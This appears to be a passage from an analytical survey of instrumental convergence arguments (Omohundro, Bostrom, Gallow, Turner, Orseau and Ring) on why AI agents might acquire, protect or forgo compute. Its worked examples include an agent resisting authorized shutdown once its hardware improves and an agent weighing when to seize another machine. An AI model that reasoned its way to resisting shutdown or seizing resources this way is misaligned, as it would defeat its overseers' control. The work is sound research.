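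Omohundro considers the utility function the most precious part of a system, because an agent with a corrupted one could work competently against its original goals. Suppose each decision normally adds 67 points by the original standard. The agent would lose 67 points per decision if its processor were destroyed, but 134 if corruption reversed its goal, because each decision would then subtract 67 points instead of adding them. It therefore has reason to check its record of its goals especially carefully, and to shut down if it can't repair an error there.

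### This processor, another one, or another agent

Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, bases the chess robot's reason to protect itself on one condition, that it plays no chess when turned off. How much being turned off matters depends on the robot's exact goal. If only games played on its present chip count, losing that chip ends all further progress toward the goal. If games played by its program count on any machine, the robot needs a working machine, but not this particular one. If the goal is for good chess to be played by anyone, the robot has reason to protect itself only if nobody else would play as well in its place.

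Bostrom argues that software agents that can easily move to new bodies or copy themselves exactly need not put much value on surviving as a particular physical object. Such agents might also exchange memories and skills until it was hard to draw a boundary between them. He suggests that it may then make more sense to follow "teleological threads", processes that share the same final values, and that the continuation of its goals is a key part of such an agent's survival.

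Copies therefore weaken an agent's reason to protect any one machine, but how much depends on what the machine is for. If ten copies of the chess robot are playing ten different games, destroying one stops a tenth of the play. If nine are playing and the tenth is an idle spare, losing the spare matters only if another machine fails before the agent can replace the spare.

Omohundro replies that copies will usually still want to preserve themselves, because each is more certain of its own commitment to its goals than of anyone else's. This is a valid reason for caution about a successor, but it may be a weak one. Suppose a successor equally good at deciding will take over if the agent fails, and the agent is 90 percent sure that the successor shares its goal. If a successor with another goal would achieve nothing the agent values, cutting the chance of failure from 5 to 1 percent is worth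 39 points instead of 391. If the agent were certain that the successor shared its goal, that reduction would be worth nothing.

The agent may even gain by handing its work to a successor. One that shares its goal and runs on a machine twice as fast would gain 13.0 points more per decision. If a successor with the wrong goal would achieve nothing, the agent should hand over its work when it is more than 84 percent sure that the successor shares its goal. If a successor with the wrong goal would lose 67.0 points per decision, the agent should be at least 91 percent sure.

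### Restarts, finished tasks and accepted shutdowns

The agent has much less reason to protect against failures it can quickly recover from. Suppose each failure now only delays a decision by 20 seconds while the agent restarts. Over 20 decisions, the agent loses 20 points on average if each decision has a 5 percent chance of failure and 4 points if the chance is 1 percent, so reducing the chance from 5 to 1 percent is worth 16 points.

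But restarts can waste a lot of computing time. Llama 3's training run on 16,384 processors had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Engineers usually handle such failures by saving progress and restarting. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* estimates that saving takes up 12 to 43 percent of training time at large scale, and that a cluster of this size loses another 8 to 17 percent to recovery.

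An agent may also run out of things to do. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". That reason to stay on ends once a robot has delivered the coffee. But Bostrom points out that an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips could make them and then keep checking that it had succeeded. If the task is worth 100 points and there is one chance in a million that the agent has made a mistake, another check can gain it at most 0.0001 points. Almost any drawback to checking would outweigh that gain. However, an agent that cares only about the paperclips may lose nothing by using more electricity, so it would still have a tiny reason to stay on.

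*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) compares the value of continuing with the value of stopping, and notes that an agent's goals may favor authorized interruption, including shutdown. It adds that even an agent that prefers to continue will resist only if its policy leads it to and it can take some action that affects the interruption.

Suppose the agent in the worked example counts defying an authorized shutdown as a loss of 1,000 points. With a 5 percent chance of failure, it loses an expected 816.3 points by being switched off, so it should comply. It still has just as much reason to buy a battery against power cuts. But if it also had a machine twice as fast, with only a 1 percent chance of failure, it would lose 1,442.6 points by being switched off, which is more than the penalty. Better hardware can therefore lead an agent to resist a shutdown it would otherwise have accepted,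 unless its goals put compliance ahead of any number of points.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) summarizes a related theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. It concerns an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to press it itself. Under Thornley's assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects if the button stays unpressed will try to stop anyone from pressing it, and one that prefers what it expects after shutdown will try to press it. One assumption is that the agent doesn't care whether it has interfered with the button. The agent with the 1,000-point penalty does care, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Thorstad also observes that self-preservation can serve one of an agent's goals without serving its goals as a whole, since its other goals may include respecting what people want.

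Conitzer considers giving an AI system the primary goal of being turned off and the secondary goal of doing useful work while it can't achieve the first. Such an agent would have little reason to protect itself, but it might still seek power to reach its off switch. It might also build other AI systems to make sure it stayed off. Conitzer therefore proposes placing the switch just outside a deliberately weak enclosure, so that an agent with any dangerous ability could quickly get out and turn itself off.

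Training might not produce the intended goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes how an agent could learn to value steps towards shutdown for their own sake and might then stay on to keep taking them.

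## Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments, and the conditions they need

Omohundro and Bostrom expect agents with very different goals to want computing resources, even though an agent's reasons to get, protect or stop using compute depend on details such as how many decisions it has left and how quickly delay does harm. If they are right, people can predict some of an advanced AI system's behavior without knowing its goal.

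### Omohundro's drives

Omohundro starts from the fact that everything an agent does, including computation, uses space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do useful work). He describes self-improving systems as devices for converting resources into expected utility, and argues that for almost any goal, an agent with more resources can do better.

Omohundro's *Rational Artificial Intelligence for the Greater Good* (2012) supports this step by pointing out that extra resources can't reduce what an agent can achieve, because the agent can leave them unused. But this shows only that extra resources do no harm. If the chess robot already finds the best move every time, a second processor won't help it win more games.

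The argument also depends on agents choosing by expected utility. Omohundro expects systems to come to choose this way as they remove their own weaknesses. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles, using up time and energy without improving its situation. Others could exploit an inconsistent agent by offering it bets that it would accept but that together guarantee it a loss. Evolution removes such flaws only when they matter in situations that animals actually meet, and Omohundro recalls a bird that attacked its reflection in a car bumper every day for a month. A self-improving system could look for its flaws and correct them before anyone exploited them.

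When an agent changes its own software or hardware, the change affects all its later decisions. Omohundro notes that an agent only has to find a more efficient algorithm once but benefits for as long as it operates, and that it gains more the sooner it makes the change. In the worked example, an algorithm that makes each step of computation count double adds 13.0 points per decision. That comes to 261 points over 20 decisions and about 13,000 over 1,000, while the work of finding the algorithm stays the same. A mistake would last just as long, so Omohundro also expects agents to study themselves closely before making changes.

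Omohundro groups the resulting tendencies into four drives: efficiency, self-preservation, acquisition and creativity (finding new ways to turn resources into utility). He expects the chess robot to break into other computers to get more processing power. Because most resources are in space, a chess robot that plans far enough ahead might want a spaceship.

Goals can override these drives, but Omohundro thinks designers will find it hard to block them one behavior at a time. Suppose a designer tries to stop the chess robot from robbing people at cash machines by giving it low utility whenever it is within ten feet of one. The robot still has a use for money, so it might rob them from slightly further away. Similarly, a penalty for breaking into one company's servers leaves the robot with a reason to break into another's. A designer can instead give a system values that allow it to run only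 on particular hardware, for a fixed period and on a fixed amount of energy. Such a system has no use for anyone else's servers, although Omohundro expects it to be less powerful and worse at handling surprises.

### How much compute a rational agent needs

Omohundro's 2012 chapter also explains why a rational agent would need so much compute in the first place. If an agent looks $N$ steps ahead, with $S$ possible sensations and $A$ possible actions at each step, the straightforward way to find the best action takes a number of operations that grows in proportion to

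$$N \cdot S^N \cdot A^N$$

With ten sensations, ten actions and ten steps, this calculation takes $10^{21}$ operations, or about 32,000 years on a machine doing a billion operations a second. Looking one step further ahead would take 110 times as long, so an agent that worked this way would gain almost nothing from a machine twice as fast. Compute is valuable to real agents because they can use approximate methods, which reach good answers with far less work.

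Omohundro describes how the best program for a task changes as compute increases. An agent with very little compute does best to take the same action every time. With somewhat more, it can respond to what it senses, and then learn from experience. With even more, it can build models of the world and plan with them, and eventually model its own reasoning.

As an agent gets more compute, its expected utility rises, usually by less with each addition, until the agent is fully rational and more compute adds nothing. A designer should therefore stop adding compute when the resources needed for the next unit would add at least as much utility elsewhere. Omohundro uses this to explain why insects persist alongside mammals, since a small brain is the better use of resources in a simple enough environment.

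This gives an agent a reason to stop acquiring compute for deliberation. Unless systems have another use for resources, this is hard to reconcile with Omohundro's warning that systems with uncontrolled drives would try to control all available resources. The chess robot can also use resources for production, since more machines let it play more games at once.

### Bostrom's thesis

Bostrom calls a means *convergent* if achieving it would make an agent more likely to reach its final goal, across a wide range of goals and situations. His *instrumental convergence thesis* is that several such means exist, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He combines it with the *orthogonality thesis*, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. A very intelligent machine might care only about counting grains of sand, but it would still have reasons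 to pursue some of the same means as machines with other goals. Bostrom expects more intelligent agents to be better at recognizing those reasons.

Compute is not a separate item on his list. It comes in under three of the items: cognitive enhancement, technological perfection and resource acquisition.

Cognitive enhancement helps an agent make better decisions, but Bostrom doesn't think every improvement is worth having. An agent that never expects to meet a clever bookmaker, or that refuses to bet, loses little by having inconsistent beliefs, and it saves the effort of correcting them. He therefore gives less weight than Omohundro does to removing every irrationality, though Omohundro also allows that some repairs may take more effort than they are worth. Bostrom expects enhancement to be very valuable in one special case, when an agent has nearly unlimited goals and a chance to become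 the first superintelligence, because it might then be able to shape the whole future as it preferred.

In discussing technological perfection, Bostrom mentions algorithms that would let a software agent think faster on its existing hardware. The agent has to weigh the benefit against the work of obtaining the new technology, learning to use it and integrating it with the technologies it already uses. Even an agent with no rivals might forgo a technology because it would never need it, values the future too little to invest, or fears that the technology would threaten its own stability.

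More resources would let a superintelligence run faster and for longer. Bostrom imagines one that cares only about what happens on its home planet. It could still have reason to collect resources from the rest of the universe, because it could use them to build computers that work out better ways of using the planet. He concedes that each addition to its resources might help much less than the one before, but he also expects further resources to keep getting easier to acquire once an agent can send out probes that copy themselves.

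Whether the agent ever stops adding computing power depends on whether the value of each doubling falls faster than its price. In the worked example, successive doublings of speed add 13.0, 8.3, 5.0 and 2.9 points per decision, and every later doubling is worth slightly more than half the one before. If the price of a doubling also halves each time, an agent that finds the first one worthwhile should never stop. But each doubling takes twice as many machines as the last, even if all the work can run in parallel, so the price per machine would have to fall by three-quarters every time. Self-copying probes might reduce the price that quickly for a while, but a company buying chips would not.

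The same issue arises for Bostrom's agent that keeps checking its 32 paperclips, which he thinks might also keep acquiring resources for more checks. Suppose finishing the task correctly is worth 100 points, the agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of having made a mistake, and each check has a 90% chance of finding a remaining mistake, which the agent then corrects. The first check adds an average of 0.09 points, the second 0.009 and the third 0.0009. If each check also lowers the score by 0.001 points, the agent should stop after two. If checking doesn't lower the score, the agent should never stop, although all the checks together can't add more than an average of 0.1 points.

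Bostrom gives the sea squirt and an agent with access to expert advice as examples of agents that have little use for more intelligence. He adds that agents without easy ways to gather resources may do better not to try, and that an agent that starts late may find that others have already taken everything within reach. Discounting the future doesn't necessarily stop an agent from expanding, because the agent discounts both the resources it will spend on a probe in the distant future and the resources that probe will collect.

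### Five premises

For compute used in deliberation, both arguments depend on the same five premises.

1. The agent loses something when it decides late or badly.
2. More compute would let it decide sooner or better.
3. It has many decisions left to make.
4. The compute is cheap enough, counting upkeep, risk and anything else the agent would have to give up.
5. The agent's self-model connects the hardware with its later decisions.

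The investment condition $H(\Delta - \kappa) > C$ combines these requirements, where $H$ is the number of decisions the agent has left, $\Delta$ is its gain per decision from more compute, $\kappa$ is the upkeep per decision, and $C$ is the price of the machine. $\Delta$ is zero if the agent loses nothing by deciding late or badly, or if more compute wouldn't help it decide. The number of decisions needed to justify getting a machine depends on how much the machine costs, and if it is free, one decision can be enough.

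An agent whose goal is to name a whole number every day, with any number and any hour equally good, has nothing to gain by deciding sooner or better. This goal is unusual, but many ordinary goals have parts like it. The chess robot, for example, may have no preference between two equally good openings.

In other cases the choice matters, but compute can't improve it. Omohundro describes an agent that can move only left or right along a line, with a reward at the left end and a punishment at the right. It should always move left, and more computation wouldn't find a better move. Compute also doesn't help a gambler with a lot to lose on a fair roulette wheel, because no calculation from the odds alone can predict which number will come up.

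A sea squirt has almost no decisions left once it has found a rock to live on. The same is true of a robot about to finish its only task, provided that checking the result has some downside. An agent with many decisions left may also find that more compute isn't worth getting, for example if it could get more only by provoking a stronger rival.

An agent whose self-model leaves out its hardware may have a reason to want a better machine but be unable to work out that it has one. Omohundro argues that the drives apply to limited systems almost as strongly as to rational ones, because insects avoid predators expertly even though their behavior is preprogrammed. But evolution fitted insects to dangers their ancestors met, and a new danger may leave them as helpless as the robot vacuum cleaner with an unplugged charger.

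### Desires drawn at random

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tests Bostrom's thesis in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He reasons that if we can't infer anything about an agent's goals from its intelligence, we can treat the goals of an undesigned superintelligence as a random draw from all possible goals. He calls his imagined agent Sia and asks whether Sia is likely to choose the means on Bostrom's list.

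Gallow represents Sia's desires by giving every complete history of the world a number for how well it satisfies them. He draws these numbers independently, with the same expected value for every history and equal chances of falling above or below it. He then proves that for any two options, however complicated, Sia's desires are equally likely to favor either one. Sia is therefore no more likely to prefer a plan that includes cognitive enhancement than one that doesn't.

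One of the three remaining biases is that Sia is somewhat more likely to choose options that leave less to chance. If an option could lead to many different histories, their values tend to average out, so the option is less likely to be the best or the worst. Gallow observes that enhancement may leave more to chance, because Sia can't foresee what it will choose once it is smarter. If so, this bias would make Sia slightly less likely to enhance itself.

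Sia is also somewhat more likely to keep its present desires in many decisions, as Bostrom predicted, and to choose options that lead to further choices. Suppose Sia is offered ten prizes, one a day, and the game ends when it takes one. Only one plan takes the prize on the first day, so if every plan is equally likely to be best, there is a 90% chance that it should wait. But a bias towards further choices doesn't always favor survival. If a safe option ended the game and Russian roulette led to more choices for the survivor, the same reasoning would favor Russian roulette.

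Gallow also objects to the inference that an agent will pursue whatever it values. He might find a billion dollars useful, but he isn't likely to try to become a billionaire, because of the time it would take and the risk of failure. An agent whose only goal is to fetch someone milk from the store as soon as possible shouldn't stop to improve its own mind on the way.

A critic who read a draft of the paper replied that none of Gallow's models contain an action that works like enhancement. The even odds apply to pairs of complete plans, while the instrumental convergence thesis is about what good plans have in common. Suppose an agent can reach two outcomes with its present technology and eight others if it improves its technology first. Any one of the eight is as likely to beat either of the two as to lose to it, yet the best of the ten requires better technology 80 percent of the time. The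 critic proposed a richer test, in which an agent has a million moves and can spend early ones on making later ones more effective, and added that modeling intelligence would require a bounded agent.

Gallow replied that he had tried to prove things about every possible decision, not about one model. He agreed that plans with an early step towards more options are favoured because there are more of them, but said they may also leave more to chance, and he didn't know which effect would be stronger in the critic's example. The critic thought one could design a version of the example in which neither effect applied and better technology still helped.

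Other readers disputed the random draw. An agent that likes a history in which it wins 60 chess games will probably like one in which it wins 61, but Gallow's method treats the two as unrelated. One reader argued that the only non-arbitrary distribution of goals is the one that training produces. Gallow had chosen what seemed to him the most natural way to be neutral about goals, and he asked his critics to propose a better one.

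Gallow's argument leaves out bounded agents, and this omission matters most for compute. He assumes that his agent, Sia, is ideally rational, so, like a logically omniscient agent, Sia has no use for compute in deliberation. His result therefore can't settle whether limited agents with random desires would benefit from compute.

The answer changes if the agent has to compute how much it values each outcome. Suppose its desires give each outcome a value between 0 and 1, independently and with every value equally likely. On its present machine it has time to evaluate four outcomes before it must choose, and the best of the four is worth 0.8 on average. A faster machine lets it evaluate nine, and the best of those is worth 0.9 on average. The agent has a reason to get the machine, whichever outcomes it turns out to like, as long as getting it loses less than 0.1 in value. Even if none of the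 original four is among the nine, the best of the nine is better than the best of the four nine times in thirteen. This advantage is modest, and it disappears if the agent's desires include a strong enough dislike of the machine.

### What it takes to promote a goal

Philosophers have long looked for means that serve people with very different aims. John Rawls based a theory of justice partly on goods that any rational person would want. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's thesis needs an account of what it means to promote a goal, and that neither of the two main accounts supports the alarming version of that thesis.

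Sharadin thinks that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with some particular alternative. On one account, an action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to be achieved, but that depends on what the action is compared with. If the comparison is with doing nothing, then doing nothing can never promote a goal, even for a job applicant who will get the job only by keeping quiet. The alternative also matters when judging whether a comparison is alarming. Almost anyone would do better to eat people than to eat poison, but this is no cause for alarm, because people seldom face that choice.

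In the same way, extreme wealth would serve nearly any goal better than having nothing, but many goals need only moderate resources. Sharadin can buy a stick of gum as easily with one dollar as with a million, and someone whose goal is to be middle class would fail by becoming too rich.

The comparisons in the worked example are already of this kind. The table shows what an agent with ten decisions left gains from doubling its speed one or more times, if each doubling uses up 60 points.

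| Doublings | Gain over ten decisions | Price | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130.5 | 60 | 70.5 |
| 2 | 213.0 | 120 | 93.0 |
| 3 | 263.0 | 180 | 83.0 |
| 5 | 309.1 | 300 | 9.1 |
| 6 | 318.6 | 360 | −41.4 |

Doubling the machine's speed five times serves the agent's goal better than leaving it unchanged, but worse than doubling it twice. Someone who compared only five doublings with none would conclude that the agent had a reason to want a machine 32 times as fast. Sharadin's objection therefore counts against the idea that more compute is always better, but doesn't rule out the value of some extra compute.

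On the other account, an action promotes a goal if it makes the world fit the goal more closely. If the goal is to count every grain of sand, counting one more grain promotes it, but owning more resources doesn't, because it doesn't add to the count. Likewise, a new processor doesn't promote the chess robot's goal until the robot wins a game with it. This seems too strict, because buying seeds would then not promote the goal of having a garden. Sharadin notes that defenders of this account usually also count raising the probability of success, which again requires naming an alternative to compare the action with.

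### Having more compute and trying to get it

Some goals are open-ended. An agent that wants to calculate digits of pi, for example, could always use another data center. Sharadin replies that nobody has shown that most goals are open-ended, and that even for goals that are, having enormous resources is different from trying to get them. Trying to get enormous resources is harder than trying to get moderate ones, and failure may be worse.

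This risk deters an agent that uses compute to deliberate more than one that uses it for production. Suppose the agent in the worked example could try to seize a machine eight times as fast as its own, but would be shut down permanently if it failed. Success would raise the net value of each decision from 67.0 to 93.3. However many decisions it has left, the agent should try only if its chance of success is above 72 percent, because it already decides well and would be risking all of that value for a limited improvement. An agent that calculates digits of pi would produce eight times as many digits with eight times the compute, so it should take the same gamble at any chance above 12.5 percent.

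Better algorithms usually involve much less risk. An agent that finds a faster way to search can use it on the machine it already has, without taking anything from anyone or adding much upkeep. Of the three ways compute enters Bostrom's argument, this one should apply to the widest range of goals. A moderate amount of extra hardware comes next, for agents that have many hard decisions ahead and an honest way to buy or rent it. Sharadin suggests that easy access to moderate resources would make extreme measures less attractive. If the agent in the worked example could rent the faster machine for 5 points per decision, it would net 88.3 without any gamble. It should then try to seize the machine only if its chance of success were at least about 95 percent.

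## Which incentives disappear when the agent is placed outside its world

The arguments for valuing compute treat an agent's processor as part of the world, something the agent can upgrade, wait for or lose. The standard formula for rational action leaves the processor out, so it assigns no value to a faster one. The best-known theorems in support of Omohundro and Bostrom also leave it out, so they explain why an agent would want computers as tools for acting on the world, but not why it would want them for its own thinking.

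### The value of speed in the standard formula

*Autonomous systems will be approximately rational* (Omohundro, 2013) gives one version of the formula. At each of $N$ time steps, the agent receives a sensory input $S_t$ and then chooses an action $A_t$.

$$A_t = \arg\max_{A_t} \sum_{S_{t+1},\dots,S_N} U(S_1,\dots,S_N)\, P(S_1,\dots,S_N \mid A_1,\dots,A_N)$$

Here $U$ is the utility of a complete sequence of inputs and $P$ is the probability of that sequence given the agent's actions. The agent expects to choose its later actions by the same rule. Omohundro says the definition has subtleties when a system can sense and modify its own structure, as an agent does when it upgrades its processor.

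Suppose one available action, $b$, speeds up the agent's processor and does nothing else, while another, $n$, does nothing at all. Let a plan $\pi$ be any rule for choosing later actions in response to later inputs. Since $b$ affects only the processor, each plan leads to the same inputs with the same probabilities after $b$ as after $n$. Utility depends only on the inputs, so $EU(b, \pi) = EU(n, \pi)$ for every plan, and therefore

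$$\max_\pi EU(b, \pi) - \max_\pi EU(n, \pi) = 0.$$

This difference is the value of the speed-up. If $b$ also uses money or a turn, its value is negative. A chess robot that followed the formula would already play the best available move in every position, so it would never order a new chip.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* proves a matching result for software. It considers an agent that can compute its formula exactly, interacts with its environment only through observations and actions, and rewrites its program only for a strict improvement. Such an agent never rewrites itself, because the old program could already take any better action that a new one would take.

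The proof about the processor assumes that computation takes no time. Otherwise, a faster agent would carry out the same plan sooner and receive different inputs. The proof also assumes that the agent always finds the best plan, because the maximum covers every possible plan, including plans that a real agent would never find.

Dropping either assumption makes some kind of compute valuable. Suppose an agent always finds a perfect decision, worth 100, but needs 40 steps to do so. If it does one step a second and each second of delay subtracts 1, it nets 60. On a machine twice as fast it nets 80, because the delay is halved. Suppose instead that delay subtracts nothing, but the agent's memory is full after 23 steps, which limits the quality of its decision. With the performance profile of the worked example, that decision is worth 90.0. Doubling the agent's speed adds nothing, but doubling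 its memory lets it do 46 steps and reach 99.0.

AIXI makes both assumptions too. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, the agent and the world take turns, so the agent's thinking takes no time. The main difference from Omohundro's formula is that AIXI isn't given the true probabilities. It uses a mixture of computable environments instead, with more weight on simpler ones.

The corresponding measure of intelligence, from *Universal Intelligence* (2007), scores an agent by its expected reward across all these environments. Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011) point out in *Measuring Intelligence through Games* that the measure ignores how the agent works, so two agents that act identically get the same score even if one needs infinitely more computation. AIXI gets the highest possible score, but Orseau and Ring (2012) write in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* that a machine built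 to follow its definition would compute forever and never act.

### Resources that widen the choice of actions

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) tries to formalize Omohundro's argument mathematically. Its model divides a universe into regions, and an agent allocates a pool of resources among them. The resources allocated to a region determine which actions the agent can take there, and some actions produce more resources. The agent's utility is the sum of how much it values the final state of each region, and it always follows the best feasible strategy.

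"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" proves that an agent outside its world will take resources from a region it doesn't care about if two conditions hold. Collecting the resources must use no more than it yields, and the resources must allow a better result elsewhere than the agent could get without them. Caring slightly about the region isn't enough to protect it. Suppose the region's final state can change the agent's score by at most 5 points, and its resources would raise the agent's score elsewhere from 100 to 110. Every optimal strategy then interferes with the region, because the gain of 10 is larger than the most the agent could lose there.

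One example is a universe made of bits. The agent can burn a bit, permanently disordering it, to get a unit of energy, or use a unit of energy to switch a bit between 0 and 1. It wants as many ones as possible in the regions it cares about. If those regions contain enough zeros, the agent burns all the bits, or all but one, in a region it doesn't care about.

A processor used only for thinking has no value in this model because it doesn't add to the agent's actions, so it doesn't allow any strategy the agent couldn't already follow. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge this problem and suggest that an incentive to acquire computing power may apply only to agents with limited reasoning, which their model doesn't cover. They also mention that the model could imitate computing resources by letting the agent's actions take effect only every hundred turns until it acquires certain resources, but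 they call such devices "somewhat ad hoc". Acquiring those resources would let the agent act more often but wouldn't improve its thinking, which is already perfect.

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) use Markov decision processes with a finite number of states to study which actions are optimal for most reward functions. They define a state's power as the average value an optimal agent could get from that state onward.

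$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

Here $R$ is a reward function drawn at random, $V^*_R$ is the total reward under the best policy, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward for the state the agent is already in. The factor in front keeps the result finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

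Suppose an agent can either shut down permanently or enter a room with two states, where it can stay in either state or move between them. If each state has a reward chosen uniformly at random between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2. Each state in the room has a power of 2/3, because the agent can settle in the better one.

The main theorems apply to any reward function and don't require rewards to be random. They concern the ways of rearranging a function's rewards among the states. If, after relabeling the states, one option offers at least everything that another does, then at least as many rearrangements favor the first option as favor the second. The theorem about actions also requires that the agent can't reach either set of states in any other way.

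*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates the counting with Pac-Man. The player can die, reach a cherry or reach an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes, and death is best in only two.

These theorems can favor owning a data center if it lets the agent reach more states, but not because it speeds up the agent's thinking. Like Gallow's ideally rational Sia, the agent has nothing left to work out. If two rooms differ only in how fast the agent's chip runs, both offer the same options, so the theorems favor neither.

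Turner and Tadepalli show that the agent doesn't have to be optimal, but their theorem doesn't make its decisions depend on compute. The theorem applies to any decision procedure that is retargetable, meaning that rearranging its settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to a larger one. An agent that chooses among the three Pac-Man outcomes at random meets this condition and survives two times in three. It doesn't think at all, so a better processor wouldn't help it.

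Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents which care about the distant future tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replies that their theorems don't establish this, partly because the results depend on how a modeler divides up the world. He replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave and in which it only counts sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most rearrangements of rewards among states favor going there. A sophisticated agent would presumably see that all these states are much the same, but then shutdown being a single state is little evidence of whether the agent would avoid it. A modeler could likewise produce a preference for larger computers by giving them more states.

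Thorstad also objects that an agent maximizes its actual values, not rearrangements of them. Turner and colleagues accept that some rearrangements may be more likely than others, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky suggested that a system told to prove the Riemann hypothesis might turn the Earth into computers. Benson-Tilsen and Soares cite this suggestion, as do Turner and colleagues. In either of their models, an agent that could write down symbols and knew how a proof checker worked would write out a proof, because that is the best sequence of actions available. It would not need computers to search for the proof, as Minsky's system does.

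### The anvil problem

AIXI assumes that it will always choose actions by its formula, so it can't represent the destruction of its own computation as a physical event. This is called the *anvil problem*, after an agent that doesn't understand what would happen to its mind if it dropped an anvil on its head.

In the interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Orseau explained that an agent outside its environment can still have a body inside it, made up of its sensors and the parts it moves. The agent can predict that an anvil would crush this body and cut the agent off from all information and reward, which may be enough to make it step aside. It has to treat only its brain as indestructible. Orseau considers this safe as long as nothing can break, age, drug or heat the brain. Otherwise, the agent may compute its actions differently from how it assumes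 it will.

The probabilities that AIXI gives to its possible next inputs can add up to less than 1, because some programs in its mixture stop producing output. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) interprets the missing probability as AIXI's estimate of the chance that it will die. For an agent that maximizes value, this is equivalent to adding a death state with a reward of 0.

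Whether an agent seeks or avoids death depends on where zero falls on its reward scale. Suppose an agent expects a reward of 0.6 on each of its ten remaining steps. Survival is worth 6 and death is worth 0. If someone subtracts 1 from every reward, survival is worth −4, while death is still worth 0. The paper proves that an agent which knows its environment will seek death if its rewards range from −1 to 0. Subtracting 1 from every reward would not change the choices of an agent that couldn't die.

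This interpretation can give AIXI a reason to prevent its destruction. It still gives AIXI no reason to care if another program takes half its processor's time, because AIXI would keep acting perfectly and without delay until it died.

### Making thought take time

Real-time reinforcement learning drops the assumption that choosing an action takes no time. In Ramstedt and Pal's version, the agent has exactly one time step to choose each action, so it responds to a situation that is one step old. If a step lasts a tenth of a second, a car traveling at 20 meters a second has moved 2 meters by the time the agent responds. A chip twice as fast would allow steps half as long, and the car would move only 1 meter.

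The engineer who chooses the chip therefore has a reason to pay for speed, but the agent doesn't, because its actions can't change the fixed length of a step. The agent also has no reason to stop thinking before the step ends, since an early answer takes effect at the same time as a late one.

Schaul and colleagues recommend testing an AI system on games that continue while it thinks, recording a "pass" until it chooses a move. How much slowness hurts the system then depends on the game. The researchers reject giving a system unlimited time and adjusting its score for the resources it used, because a "hyperactive" system could exploit such a score by acting randomly at great speed, which would multiply a small reward by a large number.

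Bounded optimality, Russell and Subramanian's standard for programs on limited machines, removes both assumptions. As Orseau and Ring describe it, a program that hasn't finished in time gets a default action. A better machine is worth the best score any program gets on it minus the best score any program gets on the old one. But this is again a value to the designer, who compares the two machines from outside.

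A decision process that deducts value for each computation gives the agent itself a reason to stop thinking. In the earlier example of the chess robot with two enemy replies to check, the plan for checking them was worth $0.1 - 1.5c$, where $c$ is the value deducted for each check. The plan is worth 0.07 when $c = 0.02$ and 0.085 when $c = 0.01$, so halving the deduction is worth 0.015 to the robot on this decision.

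The robot can act on this only if the model includes the price in the state and gives the robot an action that lowers it, such as ordering a chip. The modeler can add a power cut in the same way, after which the robot can't compute at all. Even though the robot is still outside its environment, the model with these additions gives it all three kinds of reasons: to think less, to get more compute and to protect the compute it has. The missing reasons return when the state of the hardware affects the agent's results and the agent's actions can affect the hardware. The model still assumes unlimited decision quality in one respect, because the robot follows the best plan for thinking without using any computation to find it.

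*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* proposes a way for an agent to learn the value of better hardware. An agent with limited resources can't calculate what it would decide with more, and the environment keeps changing while it slowly simulates a faster version of itself. Instead, the agent looks back over its history and calculates how much utility followed each past action. It adds these values to its record and trains a model to predict them. If past upgrades led to better results, the model can predict a high value for the next one. The method depends on suitable experience, so it offers little help with an accident that could happen only once.

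### An agent that its environment computes

Orseau and Ring put the agent inside its environment in two stages. In the first, the environment can read and change the agent's program and memory, but a separate device with unlimited computing power still runs the program and returns each result immediately. The agent now has reasons to guard its program and memory from tampering, but none to want a faster processor.

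Even this much embedding prevents any agent from being best in every environment, because for each agent some environment detects its program, always gives it a reward of 0, and gives every other agent a reward of 1. An agent may also be unable to tell whether the environment has changed its memory. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* suggests that an agent with a small amount of secure memory could store the keys for authentication codes there and use them to check the rest of its memory for changes. The agent would then have an instrumental reason to protect the secure memory.

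The next stage removes the outside device, so the environment itself runs the agent's program. Orseau and Ring call the result *space-time embedded intelligence*. The agent's actions and observations no longer appear separately, leaving only a sequence of agent states $\pi_1, \pi_2, \dots$, each of which the environment computes from those before it.

$$V(\pi_{1:t}) = \sum_{\pi_{t+1}} \rho(\pi_{t+1} \mid \pi_{1:t})\,\big[\gamma_{t+1}\, u(\pi_{1:t+1}) + V(\pi_{1:t+1})\big]$$

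Here $\pi_{1:t}$ is the history up to time $t$, $\rho$ is the probability that the environment produces a particular next state, $u$ is the utility of the history and $\gamma$ is the weight on each moment. The best agent is the highest-value initial program that fits within a given number of bits.

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^{l}} V(\pi_1)$$

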